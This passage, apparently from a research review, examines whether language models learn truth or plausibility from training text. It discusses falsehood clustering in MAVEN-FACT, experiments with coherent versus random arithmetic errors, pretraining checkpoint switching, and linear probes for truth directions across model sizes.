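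Co-occurrence could in principle help a model correct some popular errors. Suppose most writers name Sydney as Australia's capital, but those who name Canberra are the ones who give the usual answers about rivers, dates and chemical formulas. A model could then learn to associate Canberra with reliable text, even though it is the less common answer. The artificial data can't show whether a model would learn this, because they contain no popular errors.

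Their falsehoods are all random, but real ones are not. People who get Australia's capital wrong nearly always write Sydney. If every unreliable text gave the same wrong answer to each question, identifying the kind of text would still be worth exactly the binary entropy of ρ, because a model that could do so could predict every answer. Training would therefore still reward distinguishing the two kinds of text. But at ρ = 0.5 the wrong answers would be as common and as predictable as the right ones, so training would give the model no reason to treat one set as true. This problem is most severe for coherent errors, which come from applying one rule consistently.

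### Whether falsehoods cluster in real text

The account depends on false statements tending to appear together in training text. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this using MAVEN-FACT, a collection of documents in which annotators had marked each event as certain to have happened, possible, or certain not to have happened ("certain-false"). They kept 71,274 event mentions with either of the "certain" labels, and 2.09% of these were certain-false. If the labels were scattered at random, two mentions from the same document would both be certain-false about 0.044% of the time. The actual figure was 0.09%, about twice as high, and they concluded that false assertions cluster.

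The label, however, marks events that certainly did not or will not happen, rather than false assertions. *MAVEN-FACT* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024) defines it this way and told annotators to judge events from the text alone. In one of its examples, a driver braked but "was unable to stop in time". The stop is certain-false because it did not happen, but the sentence reporting this may be true. An accurate article about a cancelled concert tour could contain many such events.

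The count may even omit the events most likely to involve a false claim. When a document attributes a subjective account to someone it describes, such as an accusation that a militant group denies, the annotation rules treat the event as merely possible, and Ravfogel and colleagues discarded every event that was not certain. If an event certainly did not happen, annotators were also to give the same label to any event in the document that was a precondition for it, and this rule alone could have produced some of the clustering.

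The documents come from the introductions of Wikipedia articles about events, a third of them military conflicts (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020, *MAVEN*), although Ravfogel and colleagues describe them as news articles. Wikipedia is an unpromising place to look for clusters of false statements because its editors try to remove them.

Even if the labels were suitable for this argument, the effect would be small. Finding one certain-false event raises the chance that another mention in the same document is certain-false from 2.1% to about 4.3%, which amounts to only about 0.0003 bits of information. In artificial data with the same share of false text, where the two statements are always both true or both random, the gain would be about 0.15 bits, roughly 500 times as much. Evidence from many statements in a long document could add up, but the reward for checking any one of them would be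 tiny.

The hypothesis may still be right. Joshi and colleagues contrast the US Centers for Disease Control with InfoWars, a website that promotes conspiracy theories, and few people would expect the two to make errors at the same rate. To measure the effect, researchers would have to check the claims in a large sample of web pages against the facts and count how often false claims appear on the same page. The MAVEN-FACT annotators were instructed not to check claims against the facts.

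## What models track when truth and plausible falsehood come apart

The artificial data of Ravfogel and colleagues contained no coherent errors, meaning errors that follow a rule a predictor could learn. Such errors raise three separate questions. The first is whether a probe can detect truth in a model's activations, the second is whether the same probe still works on new subjects and new kinds of sentence, and the third is whether the model's predictions follow the truth or a plausible falsehood. The answers can differ, because a probe might detect the truth perfectly in a model that still predicts the falsehood.

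### Wrong answers that follow a rule

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models from scratch on mathematics problems with contradictory solutions. The main training text contained 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, each solved once correctly and once with an error. In one version the errors were random, so a solution might simplify 6x + 15 − 4x to 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15. In the other version the errors were coherent, following one false rule for each type of problem, such as expanding a(b + c) as ab + c. Right and wrong answers were equally common, so frequency alone could not lead a model to favour either.

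The obvious test is to compare the probability of the right answer with that of one wrong answer, but this is misleading when errors can take many forms. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of one half, matching its frequency in the training text, and can't predict which of ten possible errors will appear. It then gives each error 5%. The right answer beats any single error by ten to one, even though the model rates a right answer as no more likely than a wrong one. Krestnikov instead compares the right answer with all the possible errors together:

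share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + the sum of P(error) over all possible errors)

For the model in the example, this is 0.5/(0.5 + 10 × 0.05), or 50%. The number of possible errors makes no difference, so a model that only copies frequencies always scores 50%.

With random errors, a model with 86 million parameters gave the right answer a 59.0% share of the probability. Comparing the right answer only with the one error that appeared in the training text would have raised this to 77.6%. Smaller models scored below 50%, but this is weak evidence of what they favoured, because they also put a lot of probability on wrong answers they had never seen. A model with 3.5 million parameters trained on error-free text scored 64.1% on a similar measure, where the ideal score was 100%.

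With coherent errors, the share was between 43.5% and 48.8% at every size up to 86M. The false answers were slightly shorter on average, and shorter answers tend to get higher probability. Among problems whose answers were all the same length, the share was between 46.7% and 49.3%.

Krestnikov has withdrawn three stronger claims made in an earlier version of the paper: that models disfavour a false rule more if it is more complicated, that they slightly favour coherent errors over the truth, and that they favour the truth over random errors at every size. The first claim rested largely on comparisons with single errors. When the training text used two false rules instead of one, the share of those comparisons that the right answer won rose from 47% to 79%, but its share of the probability hardly changed (from 47.9% to 47.8%).

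A further experiment tested whether it matters that a model can predict the error. The wrong result of a multiplication was the right one plus an offset from a fixed table of ten, and the last digit of one number in the problem determined which offset to use. A model could therefore learn which error to expect. Krestnikov ran this on larger models and tested them on problems they had not seen, with these shares for the right answer:

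| Errors in the training text | 418M | 474M | 1.12B | 2.16B | 3.08B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 56.8% | 54.9% | 55.5% | 54.5% | 56.6% |
| Coherent | 50.2% | 49.9% | 49.5% | 50.7% | 49.3% |
| Predictable from one digit | 44.7% | 43.4% | 43.8% | 43.1% | 43.7% |
| None | 97.9% | 97.2% | 98.1% | 96.4% | 99.0% |

The right answer still held about 65% of the probability in the 474M model when compared only with the error that the digit selected, even though the third row seems to count against truth. Together, the two figures imply that roughly 43% of the probability went to the right answer, 24% to the selected error and a third to the other errors, so the model had learned the table only in part.

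The 65% isn't evidence of a preference for truth either, because a model that copied frequencies would score 50% on that comparison if it had fully learned which error to expect, and about 91% if it hadn't learned this at all. Krestnikov also points out that a share below 50% may only mean the model was less sure of the right answer, and the saved results can't distinguish this from a shift towards the false system.

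The pattern for coherent errors had one exception. When the false rule added a fixed offset to the first product in a solution and the remaining steps were correct, the right answer's share was 55.6% at 86M and higher in smaller models. Krestnikov has no explanation for this, so it remains unclear which false rules do as well as the true one.

Frequency mattered much more for coherent errors than for random ones. When coherent errors made up 60% of the training text, the false answer won 72% of comparisons, and at 80% it won 90%. When four random errors accompanied each right answer, the right answer still had a share of 36.1%, well above the 20% that matching the training frequencies would give.

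These experiments measured the models' outputs, not their activations, so they don't show that the models lacked the correct rules. When trained on coherent errors, 86M-parameter models still answered 35.5% of test problems correctly, compared with 52.8% when trained on random errors. The models trained on coherent errors had learned some correct mathematics alongside the false rules, but their training text didn't favor it over those rules. Real text may favor truth more, because a false claim about the world often conflicts with other things people write, while the false rules here had no consequences outside the problems themselves.

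### What is true and what sounds true

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested the language models of the time on 817 questions and found that larger models were less truthful. The best model, a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, answered truthfully 58% of the time, compared with 94% for people. Its false answers often matched popular misconceptions, which many people repeat in the same form. This is what one would expect if larger models were better at imitating human text.

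*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu et al., 2026) tested much newer models at many points during pretraining. It mainly used OLMo 3 7B and 32B, whose developers have published intermediate checkpoints. Each prompt began with obviously true or false claims and their labels, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan", labelled "False". Judging these claims by truth or by plausibility gave the same labels. The prompt ended with a claim for which the two methods gave different labels.

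The test claims were 287 surprising truths, such as that silver conducts electricity better than copper, and 277 common misconceptions, such as "Frogs are reptiles". Eight examples preceded each truth, and 100 preceded each misconception. The researchers compared the probabilities of the two labels and averaged the results over four random selections of examples.

During training, the models switched repeatedly between labelling claims by what is true and by what sounds true, so their accuracy did not rise steadily. The same happened in the 8B and 70B versions of Apertus, another family with public checkpoints. Performance on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable throughout. Wen and colleagues found similar switching in other tests that set a shallow pattern against a deeper rule. Across all the tests, larger models followed the deeper rule more often, while small ones sometimes never stopped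 following the shallow pattern. But larger models also went back to the shallow pattern at times, especially on harder tasks, and they did no better than smaller models trained with the same total amount of computation.

A single extra training step barely changed the results, so the switching was not just noise between steps. Wen and colleagues suspect that circuits for shallow patterns and circuits for deeper rules compete for a model's limited capacity, and that the most recent training data affects which of them prevails. In a small arithmetic experiment, they could push a model towards either kind of behaviour by choosing the data for further pretraining.

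A model that labels "Frogs are reptiles" as true may still have the information that it is false. The examples in the prompt fit both rules, so the model may have inferred that the task was to judge whether claims sound true. The recoveries at later checkpoints also make it unlikely that the model kept forgetting and relearning hundreds of facts. It seems more likely that the models had the information but did not reliably use it.

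Changes in how readily a model says "True" could account for some of the switching. The right label was "True" for every surprising truth and "False" for every misconception, so such a change would raise the model's score on one set and lower it on the other. A model that had really moved from plausibility to truth should improve on both sets, but Wen and colleagues found that a checkpoint's results on different datasets within the same kind of test were usually only weakly correlated. The correlations were higher for larger models.

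### Truth directions and model size

Marks and Tegmark (2023) claim in *The Geometry of Truth* that truth directions become clearer as models grow. They studied Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, using simple statements about where cities are, what Spanish words mean and which of two numbers is larger. In the 7B model, the activations for statements about numbers clustered by surface features, such as whether the word "eighty" appeared. In the 13B model, true and false statements separated, but "larger than" and "smaller than" statements did so in opposite directions, so a probe trained on one kind would reverse the labels on the other. In the 70B model, a single direction separated true from false statements of both kinds.

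Marks and Tegmark also checked whether their probes were only detecting how likely a sentence was. Negated statements are a useful test because the most probable ending for "The city of Paris is not in" is "France", which makes the statement false. They trained separate probes to distinguish likely from unlikely endings in text that made no factual claims. On datasets where the likelier statements tended to be false, these probes did worse than chance at telling true statements from false ones, so the activations carried information about truth beyond the likelihood of the wording.

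But a statement can also be plausible because many people believe it, and Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they can't separate truth from common belief using their statements. Their results don't conflict with those of Wen and colleagues, because a model could distinguish true statements from merely likely wording and still treat popular misconceptions as true.

Their interventions are also less conclusive about whether the model tracks truth or likelihood. They shifted the 13B model's activations along a truth direction while it judged false translations of Spanish words, which moved its answers up to 85% of the way towards those it gave for true translations. Shifting the activations along a direction taken from the likely and unlikely endings moved the answers 70% of the way. Truth and likelihood were almost perfectly correlated for these translations, so the experiment could not show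 which the model was using.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, first tested whether a probe alone could create the appearance of a truth direction. They replaced the trained parameters of Llama 3.1 8B with random ones and trained four kinds of probe on statements about animals. The probes' AUC was between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the normal model. The separation must therefore come from the model's training, although any other learned property that coincides with truth would give the same result.

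They then trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions, the kind of test the 2023 probes had failed. They counted any AUC above 0.5 as a success, which is a low bar.

| Model | Topics on which probes carried over to negated statements |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0 of 6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 6 of 6 |

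Bao and colleagues conclude that the earlier failures were due more to the models than to the probes, and that more capable models represent truth more consistently. Size explains only part of this, since Llama 3.1 8B did as well as the larger but older Llama 2 13B, and Levinstein and Herrmann's probes had failed on a model with about 30 billion parameters. The improvement from five topics to six came from later training in following instructions, not from size.

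In *From Directions to Cones*, Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) searched for directions whose removal from a model's activations would make it answer "No" to a true statement. Removing a single direction worked almost every time in all five models tested, which ranged from 2B to 14B parameters. When they looked for five independent directions and tried random mixtures of them, the answer still switched at least 97% of the time in the models of 7B and above, but only 65% of the time in Qwen 3B and 27% in Gemma 2B. Larger models may therefore have several directions that affect these answers. But the search rewarded directions for changing "Yes" to "No" and back, so some of them may control which word the model outputs rather than its assessment of the statement.

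### How far a truth direction carries

A probe that handles negation can still fail on other kinds of statement. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) varied how much work it takes to determine whether a statement is true. Their simplest statements placed one city in a country. Harder ones required counting, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." They also used equations with one, two or three operations. They tested four models with 2B to 9B parameters and reported most fully on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

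In that model, probes trained on the simplest statements were almost perfect from the fourth layer onwards. But between the fourth and tenth layers they got negated statements almost exactly backwards. This reversal disappeared in the middle layers. Probes from later layers worked well on negated statements and on pairs of facts joined by "and", but not on counting. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUC of only 0.57 on lists of five, although one trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. For equations with three operations, even probes trained on two-operation equations stayed below 0.65.

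One possible reason is that the models hadn't worked out the answer, since nothing in the text required them to. Poulis and colleagues did not test whether the models could correctly say if these statements were true, so their results don't show whether the models failed to work out the answer or stored it in a form the probes couldn't read.

They tried something close to Levinstein and Herrmann's suggestion of prompting a model to think about a statement before probing it. Adding "Is the following correct?" changed the truth directions considerably. For simple facts, the directions with and without the question were almost at right angles in some layers. The question also helped some probes generalise. Those trained on two-operation equations had generalised only weakly to simple facts without the question, but reached an average AUC of 0.96 with it. The question did not solve the problem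 with harder statements.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, examined what happens when a model has no basis for judging a statement true or false. They tested 16 models of roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters on true and false statements about cities, medicines and word meanings, and on statements with invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They counted the statements with invented names as neither true nor false for the model, since it could have learned nothing about them. Standard probes often labelled these statements true or false with high confidence, even with an added procedure that let them abstain.

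They then trained separate probes for "true", "false" and "neither", which did better and carried over better to other subjects. The directions for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites, as they would be if truth and falsehood were opposite ends of a single scale. This may be partly because each probe also had to reject the statements with invented names. The "neither" probe may also have learned to recognise unfamiliar words instead of a lack of knowledge, and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad accept that statements with invented names are an imperfect stand-in for facts a model doesn't know. The standard probes' failure is still a problem for anyone who wants to use them on questions whose answers nobody knows, because a high-confidence result might not reflect anything the model had learned.

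Two further experiments by Bao and colleagues come closest to testing probes against falsehoods that a model treats as plausible. In the first, they put five answered exam questions before the one they probed. Making three of the five answers wrong hardly affected how accurately the probes classified the final answer, so the probes were not simply following the pattern of the prompt.

In the second, they had Llama 3.1 8B generate 20 answers to each trivia question, and 55.3% of the answers were correct. A probe trained on simple statements accepted 80.3% of the answers, and 64.1% of those it accepted were correct. That means it accepted about 93% of the correct answers but also about 65% of the wrong ones. A stricter threshold would have rejected more of the wrong answers, but also more of the correct ones.
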